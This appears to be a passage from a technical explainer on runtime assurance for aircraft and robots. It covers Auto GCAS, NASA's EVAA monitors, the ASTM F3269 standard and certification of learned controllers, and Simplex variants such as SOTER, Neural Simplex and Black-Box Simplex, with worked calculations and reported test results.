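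The researchers also worried that pilots might trust the system too much and use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they could safely fly. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. This assumption matters because the system doesn't stop every crash, and if pilots take more risks, more of them will end up in situations it can't handle. The false-alarm problem also still attracts research. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that earlier work had not addressed it sufficiently and proposes a new design.

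### From flight tests to saved pilots

By 2009, the developers had spent 22 years working on ground and air collision avoidance using a research F-16. The tests had involved more than 40 evaluation pilots and over 2,500 automatic recoveries. In 1995, the collision avoidance system prevented the loss of the research aircraft.

A new series of flights then tested a version for operational use. Engineers simulated every run first. Over smooth terrain, initial runs left at least 4 seconds available. The crew then reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they reached the limit of their comfort. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that operates its fighters, reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries "without a single failure" by autumn 2010.

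The 1,670 successful runs are strong evidence that the recovery mechanism works, but they can't demonstrate extreme reliability. Even if the runs were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 560. The runs were also planned in advance, with engineers watching for problems.

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on operational F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system saved two pilots within four months. The first pilot was in a steep dive to attack a ground target.

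On 5 May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The cockpit warnings went off, and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up.

The aircraft recovered at about 3,000 feet above the ground, which was high for Auto GCAS. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* explains that the system's prediction was based on the throttle staying at full afterburner, so it allowed more height for the recovery. An unconscious pilot can't reduce the throttle, so the caution was reasonable. The aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so another second's delay would have used up much of the remaining height.

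Auto GCAS was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016 and reached the F-35 in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page that was online in December 2025, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This is the highest official count of lives saved. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is fairly clear when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

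The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe the system as designed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents, so the figure refers to the share of past accidents within its scope. It does not mean that the system fails in 2% of recoveries, and the share of future accidents it prevents could differ.

### Controllers that adapt in flight

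The Air Force Research Laboratory also worked with Barron Associates, an engineering company, on runtime assurance for adaptive flight control. This work is closer to Simplex's original purpose because the unverified controller is software. An adaptive controller changes its own settings as the aircraft flies, for example to compensate for damage to a wing. Engineers can't test every combination of settings it might reach, so a fallback with fixed settings is an obvious safeguard.

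The fallback may be least useful when it is most needed, such as after damage to the aircraft. Suppose damage halves the effect of a control surface. The adaptive controller can learn to command larger movements, while the fixed fallback continues to command movements that suit an undamaged aircraft. If the decision module used a safe set calculated before the damage, it might switch to the fallback even when only the adaptive controller could fly the aircraft. RSimplex solves this problem only for damage within a known limit.

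Hobbs and colleagues list advanced flight control among the applications of Simplex with an explicit safe set. Auto GCAS doesn't need to calculate such a set because it predicts one short recovery. Predicting how a damaged aircraft would respond to a fallback controller is much harder than predicting how an undamaged one would pull up.

### Escape routes for smaller aircraft

An F-16 can usually avoid hitting the ground by climbing, but a small aircraft may not have enough power to climb over a ridge and may need to turn instead. NASA therefore built a version of the system with several possible escape maneuvers.

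In May 2012, its engineers tested this version on a small research drone called DROID. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports that the software ran as an Android smartphone app connected to the drone's autopilot. The software repeatedly pulled the drone up or turned it sharply to avoid rocky terrain. A photograph in NASA's *DROID* (2012) shows the drone escaping a desert ridge with a hard climbing turn to the right.

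If a system has several fallback manoeuvres, its safe set contains every state from which at least one still works. Suppose a drone approaching a ridge could wait another 0.5 seconds and still climb over it, 2 seconds and still turn left, or 3 seconds and still turn right. If the system could only climb, it would have to intervene within half a second, but with all three manoeuvres it can wait almost 3 seconds, and the pilot may turn away in that time. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a popular approach, in which the system uses the last available manoeuvre just before it is too late.

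More manoeuvres mean fewer nuisance recoveries, but engineers have to verify each one and the computer has to predict several paths. The system also has to keep following the manoeuvre it chose, since the others may no longer work.

Tech Briefs reports successful demonstrations of similar systems on an F-16, a small drone and a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine light aircraft. The software can also run on a tablet and alert the pilot to fly the manoeuvre. This is cheap and easy to install, but it again depends on a conscious pilot who responds correctly. The Air Force also pursued automatic recovery for less agile aircraft. Gahan (2019) improved a version that has several escape paths and reported its flight tests in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*.

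### Several monitors and a moral compass

NASA next asked how one aircraft could follow several safety rules at once. Its *Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture*, or EVAA, has separate monitors for hazards such as terrain, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. NASA wanted trusted conventional software to have authority over machine learning components, so that those components would need less demanding certification.

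Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to a single "mother of all" monitor because simple monitors are easier to verify. But two monitors may demand different manoeuvres, so EVAA includes a way to resolve such conflicts.

1. Each monitor checks for its own hazard. If it finds one, it requests a manoeuvre and reports the consequence of the hazard.
2. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the most serious consequence.
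3. Another component translates the selected manoeuvre into instructions for the existing autopilot.

The ranking puts human life first, then the aircraft, then its mission. Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, classes a collision with another aircraft as a loss of life and a collision with the ground as a loss of property. This makes sense for a drone over empty land, but a crash in a crowded street would have to be ranked differently.

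Simplex guarantees that the fallback can keep all the safety rules from any state in the safe set. Separate monitors don't provide this guarantee, because each may have a manoeuvre that keeps its own rule even when no manoeuvre keeps them all. For example, the only turn that avoids a tower may take the drone into forbidden airspace. The Moral Compass then selects which rule the drone will break.

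Choosing the most serious request could also needlessly break a less important rule. If turning either left or right would avoid the tower, but turning left would lead into forbidden airspace, the drone should turn right. A monitor that requested only a left turn would miss this option. Skoog's diagram of a later version of EVAA includes a ranked list of manoeuvres that are *not* viable, which could help the system find a manoeuvre that satisfies more of the rules.

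EVAA also has a second switch for emergencies and an integrity manager that checks whether the system's components are working and their data are consistent. If part of the system fails, the aircraft can head for a landing site while its safety monitors keep working.

Flight tests of the first version began in May 2017. In one test, control passed among software that followed a route, a monitor for a no-fly zone and a monitor that avoided a 600-foot obstacle. This showed that the system could handle a conflict in flight, though Skoog's slides do not give the number of runs or failures. The work informed ASTM F3269, an industry standard published in October 2017.

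The next version of the software hosted several safety monitors and resolved conflicts between them. According to *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, NASA's team moved from flight testing to linked simulators in different places when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted tests. In *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft*, Norris and Warwick reported plans to fly the software on two HQ-90 drones.

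### Guarding drones with separate software

Three other NASA projects divided the work of runtime assurance differently. Safeguard is a device that works independently of a drone's autopilot to keep the drone inside permitted airspace, and it can end the flight if the drone is about to leave. ICAROUS is onboard software that helps drones avoid other aircraft and forbidden areas. Copilot generates monitoring programs from written descriptions of what should always be true during operation. It only detects violations, so engineers have to supply the response.

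Ending a flight is a simple fallback, but its timing also depends on the aircraft's state. If a drone's motors stop while it is flying level at 10 metres per second, 44 metres above the ground, it will fall for about 3 seconds and travel 30 metres forwards, ignoring air resistance. The system therefore has to stop the motors at least 30 metres before the boundary, and this is safe only if nobody is underneath.

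Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) argue that designers should compare such protections partly by the cost, time and uncertainty of verifying them. By that measure, cutting a drone's motors over an empty field may be better than an elaborate avoidance manoeuvre, but the comparison changes when the drone flies over people.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new control software. AI agents have flown it in a project run by DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, reports over 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026. In September 2023, the agents flew the first dogfight between an AI-controlled aircraft and a human-piloted one. In early 2026, the software evaded a simulated surface-to-air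 missile, although the article's title calls the attack real.

Human safety pilots on board could disengage the AI with a switch. This reverses the roles in Auto GCAS, with the human as both decision module and fallback controller. MiGFlug reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch. If so, the agents flew well enough to satisfy them, but the flights provide little evidence about whether a pilot could have taken over in time. The report also covers only the manual switch, so automatic protections may have intervened.

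A pilot may have very little time to intervene. The aircraft flew towards each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet. If 1,200 miles per hour was their combined closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. Unless the aircraft were already on paths that would miss each other, the safety pilot would have had to recognise a mistake, disengage the AI and change course within that time.

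The Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook for testing autonomous systems includes runtime assurance as a method, along with continuous and adversarial testing. An automatic guard could react faster than a safety pilot, but in a dogfight it would have to predict an opponent's movements as well as its own aircraft's. Auto GCAS has an easier task because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move.

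## What do aviation standards ask of a runtime assurance system?

The US Air Force decides which software may fly its own fighters, but a civil aircraft needs approval from an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Approval depends partly on evidence about how the software was developed, which engineers can't easily produce for a neural network. Runtime assurance lets them shift most of the burden of proof from the network to the system that guards it.

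### Why learned software is hard to certify

Engineers first assess what would happen if a system failed, and aviation rules sort the effects into five classes: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. Each class corresponds to a *design assurance level*, from A for the most severe to E for the least, and higher levels require more rigorous evidence. The level also depends on the aircraft. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, level D may be enough for a system whose failure could make a small drone lose control.

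The target in commercial aviation is no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show that a system meets this target, because 95% confidence would require about three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to complete them.

The authorities therefore look at how engineers built the system. Under the usual standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, engineers trace requirements from the whole aircraft down to each component and its code. A reviewer can then find the requirement that explains any piece of code.

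Training breaks this chain because nobody derives a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) from a requirement, so the engineer can't explain what any one weight is for. Engineers also normally list the ways a component could fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned component's abnormal behaviour in advance.

The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed during operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assess a fixed network before it flies and each update separately. They can't do that for a system that changes in flight, so they have to assure the learning process itself. In 2024 the FAA expected research on this problem to stay at an early stage for more than three years.

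### Moving the burden to the guard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues argue for runtime assurance. They wrote the paper while helping to revise F3269, the main industry standard on the subject. Engineers determine the assurance level that the unverified function would normally need. Every part of the guard must meet that level, but the function itself need not. For example, if a failure of the function could be catastrophic, the guard must meet level A.

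This allows a manufacturer to use parts that it could not otherwise certify, such as a car component with a long service record but none of the paperwork that aviation requires. The manufacturer should also be able to improve the function after certification without repeating most of that work.

A rough calculation shows how much the guard has to achieve. Suppose a disaster happens only when the function needs rescuing and the guard fails to rescue it. The rate of disasters is then

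λ × *p*,

where λ is how often the function needs rescuing per flight hour and *p* is the chance that the guard fails when needed. If the function needs rescuing once in a thousand hours, the guard may fail at most once in a million rescues to meet the one-in-a-billion target. If the function needs rescuing every hour, the guard may fail only once in a billion.

Testing can't establish either figure in practice. Even the 1,670 test recoveries by Auto GCAS fall far short of the number needed. Engineers therefore need a guard simple enough to verify by analysis.

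The calculation also assumes that whatever disrupts the function doesn't make the guard more likely to fail. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) treat this as a requirement. Conditions that make the guarded system fail must not disable the monitor or the backup, and the monitor should be as independent of that system as possible.

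In 2016, Hook and colleagues applied the argument to autopilots for small aircraft. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the proposal would let owners fit cheap, advanced, off-the-shelf autopilots to existing aircraft, with runtime assurance to keep them safe. Hook and colleagues outlined an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim of safety, and reported preliminary experiments on piloted and unpiloted aircraft. They also argued that any assurance work the autopilot's manufacturer has already done can earn partial credit, so engineers need not treat the autopilot as a complete unknown. In the calculation above, such evidence could justify a lower λ.

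### The parts of F3269

ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, approved the first edition of F3269 in September 2017 and the second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, in July 2021. The second edition's components correspond closely to the parts of Simplex, and Nagarajan and colleagues match Sha's two controllers to the standard's complex function and recovery function.

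| F3269 component | What it does | Simplex counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Does the main job without accepted evidence of safety | Advanced controller |
| Recovery Function (one or more) | Produces outputs intended to keep the system safe | Fallback controller |
| Safety Monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects which function's output to use | Decision module |
| RTA Switch | Passes on the selected output | Decision module |
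| Input Manager | Checks incoming data and gives the other parts only data they can rely on | No separate part |

Simplex proofs usually assume accurate sensor data, whereas F3269 assigns the task of checking it to the Input Manager. One way to check is to compare independent measurements using a known model of how the aircraft behaves. For example, if a drone's satellite receiver shows it climbing while its pressure sensor shows it descending, at least one of the readings is wrong.

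F3269 defines two kinds of limit. The system must never cross the *predefined bounds*, and crossing one counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system. The *trigger threshold* lies inside these bounds and marks where the monitor switches the source of the output. The gap between them must allow for every delay in the recovery. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. It needs 0.1 seconds to process sensor data, 0.1 seconds to decide and 0.3 seconds to begin braking, so it travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 40 metres to stop. The trigger threshold must therefore be at least 50 metres from the edge, plus any safety buffer.

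Designers also have to work out the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, if a drone's monitor works at heights up to 120 metres, but its only recovery function is a parachute that needs 40 metres to open, the system covers heights from 40 to 120 metres. Below 40 metres, the designers have to add another recovery function or forbid the complex function from operating.

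Coverage is similar to the safe set, but it also depends on whether the monitor can detect the problem. Designers choose which variables describe coverage, such as speed or sensor range, and they need to check combinations of these variables. For example, the car from the earlier sections can stop from speed 2 at some distances and from a distance of 0.5 at some speeds, but not from speed 2 at a distance of 0.5.

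Brat and Pai cite several of the standard's mandatory requirements:

- Designers must develop the guard's components to the assurance level that the safety analysis demands.
- The Input Manager must give the Safety Monitor trustworthy data.
- A recovery function's output must be available at the moment the monitor selects it.
- The output must always come from exactly one source, the one the monitor has selected.
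- The design must deal adequately with delays, sudden jumps and instability when control changes hands.

The drafters left the method of finding the safe boundary to designers, so an ellipsoid or a predicted recovery could both be acceptable.

### What changed in 2021

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the 2017 and 2021 editions, shows that both the standard's scope and its definition of a complex function became broader. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition is still mainly intended for them, but may also apply to piloted aircraft and ground systems. In 2017, a complex function meant software whose behaviour was difficult to predict. It now means any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted assurance practices, which includes simple, predictable parts that lack the paperwork.

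In the 2017 edition, the monitor watched only the safety of the aircraft. The 2021 edition also lets it watch the complex function directly, so it can reject a nonsensical command before the aircraft reacts. The guarded system can now be an engine or a program that combines sensor readings, not just a whole aircraft. A person may serve as the complex function, as in Auto GCAS, or as a recovery function.

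The new edition also covers systems with several monitors. The designer must now set a clear order of priority so that the switch receives one unambiguous instruction. The standard doesn't specify that order, and its drafters still recommended more research on conflicts between monitors. NASA had applied the 2017 edition to EVAA, which uses a Moral Compass to settle conflicts, and Nagarajan and colleagues report that ideas from this work influenced the revision.

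The 2021 edition added worked examples to its appendices. In one, a machine learning autopilot keeps learning as it flies. The guard takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot is a second backup who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. Another is based on a German cargo drone project, where the guard ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. The safety argument depends partly on flying over unpopulated land, where a crash is less likely to hurt anyone. This kind of guard would not work on an airliner, because ending the flight would endanger the passengers.

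### A standard is not an approval

An industry standard is a document that a committee has agreed on. It becomes an accepted *means of compliance* when an aviation authority agrees that following it is a way to satisfy a regulation. Certification is a further step, in which the authority examines the evidence for a particular design and approves it.

F3269 is an industry standard, and ASTM International still lists the 2021 edition as active. Its committee wrote in 2017 that it expected the standard to become an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one, and expressed a similar hope in the 2021 edition. But an authority has to decide whether to accept it, so a manufacturer can't assume that following F3269 will be enough.

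The FAA's roadmap treats runtime assurance for AI as a research topic and poses three questions:

1. Did the designers build the model for judging the system correctly?
2. If the backup can guarantee safety, why not use it as the primary system?
3. How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

The second question is easy to answer for Simplex, because its fallback is safe but performs less well. The answers to the other two depend on the aircraft. The FAA planned to gain experience through individual projects, starting with less critical functions, and expected its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI. It has also funded other approaches, including one that Paul, Prince and colleagues develop in a report for the FAA. Their approach is based on *Overarching Properties*, which are roughly that the designers understood what the system should do, built it correctly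 and did not introduce unacceptable side effects.

In 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that uses supervised or unsupervised learning and that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA left reinforcement learning for a later extension and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

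A separate standard, ARP6983/ED-324, will cover the development of machine learning systems themselves. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, is writing it. The committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, has worked since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A report on how far the standard fits reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

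A standard that covers the development of reinforcement learning agents will therefore take longer to arrive than one for most other learned systems. F3269 could already apply to such an agent, because its definition of a complex function doesn't depend on how engineers produced it. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly describe runtime assurance as a near-term path to certification. But the path is still mostly untried in civil aviation. The FAA's roadmap names no aircraft certified on this basis, and the record of Auto GCAS comes from military aircraft.

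### Does a guard excuse a bad controller?

Brat and Pai object to using a guard as a reason to skip assurance of the function it guards. The whole system needs to be safe, and the guard and the function could interact in ways nobody predicted. Evidence about the function also provides a second layer of defence. They present this position as a difference from F3269, which supports runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the traditional process.

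Under F3269, designers "should not use RTA as a substitute for poor complex function design". The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a designer could ignore this advice and still comply.

The argument for requiring less evidence for the function is that a guard built to the full assurance level already protects against the worst the function can do. Requiring the same evidence for both would also remove much of the reason for having a guard, because developers can't produce that evidence for a learned function.

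The reply is right that the function doesn't need the full traditional evidence, but it still needs some. In the earlier calculation, a function that needs rescuing every hour requires a guard a thousand times more reliable than a function that needs rescuing every thousand hours does. Engineers therefore need to know roughly how often the function will need rescuing, and partial credit of the kind Hook and colleagues proposed is a sensible way to use that estimate. The 2017 edition of F3269 warns that repeated rescues during a single mission may mean the complex function isn't working properly. If the recovery function has to fly most of the mission, the designers have little reason to keep the complex function.

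## What changes when the advanced controller is a neural network or the fallback is unverified?

The Simplex proof still holds when the advanced controller is a neural network. But unlike an ordinary program, a network can learn from the commands the decision module rejects. To benefit from this, the system needs a safe way to give control back to the network.

The fallback controller is often harder to deal with. Complicated machines may have no verifiable fallback. Engineers also have to design the switching rule separately for each system, as Nesti and colleagues point out in their work using Simplex to guard neural networks in two applications.

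### Returning control safely

In some early Simplex systems, a controller that sent one bad command stayed disabled until someone turned it back on. This makes sense for a faulty upgrade but wastes a network that is usually right. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) worked out when a system can return control to the advanced controller automatically. SOTER is a programming framework for robots in which the programmer supplies an advanced controller, a fallback and the switching conditions, and the compiler generates the decision module.

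Let *S* be the safe set, *H* a smaller set inside it, and Δ the time between checks. The decision module switches to the fallback if any sequence of commands could take the plant out of *S* within 2Δ. It returns control once the plant is in *H*. Desai and colleagues call such a module *well-formed* if it meets these conditions:

1. Both controllers run at least once every Δ and control the same outputs.
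2. Under the fallback, a plant that starts in *S* never leaves it.
3. Under the fallback, a plant that starts anywhere in *S* eventually reaches *H* and stays there for at least Δ.
4. From *H*, no sequence of commands can take the plant out of *S* within 2Δ.

They prove that a well-formed module keeps the plant in *S* forever, provided the fallback starts in charge or the plant starts far enough inside *S*. Condition 2 guarantees safety while the fallback is in charge. When control returns to the advanced controller, condition 4 guarantees safety until the next check. Each later check either finds that the plant can't leave *S* within 2Δ or switches early enough for the fallback to take over before the plant can leave. The proof doesn't use condition 3, which is there to ensure that the advanced controller eventually gets control back.

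In the earlier run where a car accelerates towards a wall from a distance of 1.75, a module that checked one step ahead braked at 1.3 seconds. SOTER's rule checks two steps ahead, so it would brake at 1.2 seconds and stop the car 0.31 short of the wall instead of 0.06. The extra step leaves time for a fallback that doesn't start immediately.

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone with one module to plan a route, one to follow it and one to protect the battery. A second theorem shows that well-formed modules remain safe together if no two of them control the same output. However, SOTER can't make one module switch in response to another switching, which the rover in Component-based Simplex does.

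It is easy to choose the wrong safe set. For the battery module, Desai and colleagues define it as every charge above zero, but a drone high in the air with 1% charge may be unable to land, which would violate condition 2. The module still protects the drone because its switching rule reserves enough charge to land from the greatest height the drone reaches.

The drone finished a short course in 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 24 seconds with the fallback alone, and 14 seconds with SOTER. The advanced controller alone could cause collisions. In 104 hours of simulated flight with SOTER, the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and the fallbacks prevented 109 potential failures. But the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the fallback, but the computer didn't run it soon enough.

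If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 rescues, about a quarter of the emergencies ended in a crash. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, because condition 1 had failed. The software relied on ordinary operating system timers, which don't guarantee when a program will run. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but left that for future work. A follow-up, *SOTER on ROS* (2020), brings the framework to the Robot Operating System, a common software platform for robots.

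### Learning from rejected commands

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the verified fallback and adds a component that retrains the network while the fallback is in control.

1. The network proposes a command that would take the plant out of the safe set. The decision module rejects it, and the fallback takes over.
2. The network keeps proposing commands, but none of them reach the plant.
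3. At each step, the retraining component simulates what the proposed command would have done. It gives the command a large penalty if the result is unsafe, and otherwise scores its performance.
4. The component adds the result to a pool of training examples and updates the network.
5. The decision module returns control to the network when the reverse-switching condition holds.

The component could instead train the network on the fallback's commands, but the network might then imitate the fallback's poor performance. Penalising unsafe proposals also seems to matter. In a separate pendulum experiment, networks trained only on safe commands made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties made none.

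SOTER returns control to the advanced controller only where the plant would stay safe for a while under *any* commands. Neural Simplex can return it sooner, because it simulates the actual network for several steps and checks whether the decision module would reject any of its commands. The plant stays safe even if this prediction is wrong, because the module keeps checking every command.

A simpler method is to wait until the plant is well away from the edge of the safe set. Phan and colleagues used this for a simulated rover that drives to a target past 12 obstacles. At the rover's top speed, the decision module rejects a command that would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

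After 5 million steps of initial training, they ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 runs and controlled the system for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, stopping a run if the network output an unsafe command.

| Training | Unsafe command | Ran out of time | Reached target |
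|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 3 million more updates of initial training instead | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining was far more efficient than continuing the original training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the examples, many of which came from states near the edge of the safe set. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much retraining would help in a new environment. The retrained network still made unsafe proposals in 8 runs, so it still needed the fallback.

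Their second main experiment was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar to a dangerous level, and the controller cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The fallback can only turn off the pump, so it has to act before the excess insulin takes effect.

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained this network at first. By itself, it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it never did, and its average reward rose from 824 to 2,402. During retraining, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. A pendulum network, also deliberately undertrained, improved from 976 unsafe runs in 1,000 to none.

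These improvements are large partly because the networks performed so poorly at first. The pancreas figures are also hard to reconcile, because each of the 250 takeovers should have produced at least one network update, but the paper reports only 61. The rover result is therefore better evidence that retraining can help a reasonably competent network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this kind of cooperation between the trusted and untrusted parts to perception, the interpretation of sensor data.

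### Checking a plan instead of a controller

Engineers can calculate an ellipsoid and a matching fallback for a linear plant, but Mehmood and colleagues point out that there is no equally direct method for nonlinear plants. Their Black-Box Simplex therefore allows an unverified fallback. The fallback produces a complete plan at every step, and the decision module checks the plan before using it.

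1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with this command and continues with a recovery.
3. The decision module simulates the plan, or computes reachable sets if there are disturbances.
4. If the plan is *permanently safe*, the module stores it in place of the old plan. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
5. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps repeating it.

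A plan is permanently safe if the plant breaks no safety rule while following it, or afterwards while repeating its last command forever.

The safety proof is by induction. If the module has a permanently safe plan and sends its first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the plant's new state. The module replaces that plan only with another that has passed the check, so it always has a safe plan, however bad the two controllers are. The proof requires a permanently safe plan at the start, and every plan must end with a command that is safe to repeat forever.

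In the car example, the car at 1.2 seconds is 1.03 from the wall and moving at speed 1.2. From there, a good fallback proposes one more step of acceleration, 13 steps of full braking, and then no acceleration. The car would stop 0.06 short of the wall, so the module accepts the plan.

Now suppose the fallback has a bug and proposes only five steps of braking. The car would roll into the wall, so the module rejects this plan and uses the one it stored at 1.1 seconds. The next command in that plan is to brake, and the car stops 0.31 short of the wall. The bug makes the car stop earlier than necessary but doesn't make it crash.

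A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the advanced controller stays in charge if each of its commands leaves some way to recover, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

### Robots and F-16s crossing a circle

In the first set of tests, simulated robots started around a circle and had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers chose commands by numerical optimisation, and Mehmood and colleagues made them unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. With seven robots, the fallback proposed an unsafe plan at step 11, and the robots recovered by following the stored plan. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans. All 12 robots reached their targets, and none came within 1.724 units of another.

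Mehmood and colleagues report the ten rejections but not how many plans the module checked, so the rate of unsafe proposals is unknown.

The module's check on the end of a robot plan also has a gap. It requires that the robots' straight paths after the plan don't cross, but this doesn't guarantee that the robots stay 1.7 units apart. If two robots are on parallel paths half a unit apart, the one behind could overtake the other much too closely. This probably didn't matter in the tests, because the fallback was meant to send every robot outwards from the circle.

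In the second set of tests, the advanced controller told simulated F-16s to fly straight across a circle, which would have made them collide at the centre. The fallback used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were designed for two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues used them for up to 15. The table compares the networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

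| Number of aircraft | Closest distance with networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three and 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex made an unsafe system safe. With four, the networks were already safe, but they diverted the aircraft much more than necessary. In a test with seven aircraft, the networks alone allowed two to come within 277 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex prevented collisions with the minimum separation set at 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and changing this distance didn't require retraining the networks.

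The initial plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles. Later plans had to end with the wings nearly level and the distance between every pair of aircraft increasing for several seconds. This is a better test than the one for the robots, because two aircraft that are moving apart while flying straight at constant speed will keep moving apart.

The aircraft tests don't establish that the checks are fast enough for real flight. The module makes a decision every two seconds, and a laptop can simulate one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulates 15 aircraft one after another, it can cover only about seven seconds of each one's flight before the next decision. Checking a longer plan would require faster or additional processors. The robot checks were much faster, taking about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with disturbances.

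### Choosing among several fallbacks

Two projects at TU Bergakademie Freiberg show what happens when the model behind the safe set is incomplete. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a reinforcement learning agent to drive a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The fallback steered towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path.

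They estimated the safe set from 1,190,700 simulations of the fallback on random paths. Once the fallback took over, it kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in those simulations. On a simulated square track, an agent whose training they had deliberately cut short strayed up to 2.753 metres from the path without Simplex and up to 0.936 metres with it.

Even so, the robot strayed further than the 0.681 metres the simulations had predicted. The square track had sharper turns than the random paths, so the simulations had missed the worst cases. The long recovery time also reduced performance. A fully trained agent averaged 0.73 metres per second on the square track, but with Simplex it averaged 0.49, the same as the fallback.

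*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to reduce how often the safety system intervenes. A fallback may be able to recover from a state on a straight path but not on a tight bend, so a single safe set for all paths must exclude many states that are safe on most of them. The method instead calculates a separate safe set for each range of path curvature before operation. During operation, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and treats as safe only the states in every relevant set.

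They also use two fallbacks. One drives at up to 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and generally recovers faster. The decision module accepts a command from the advanced controller if at least one fallback could recover from the state predicted to follow. During a recovery, it can switch from the slower fallback to the faster one.

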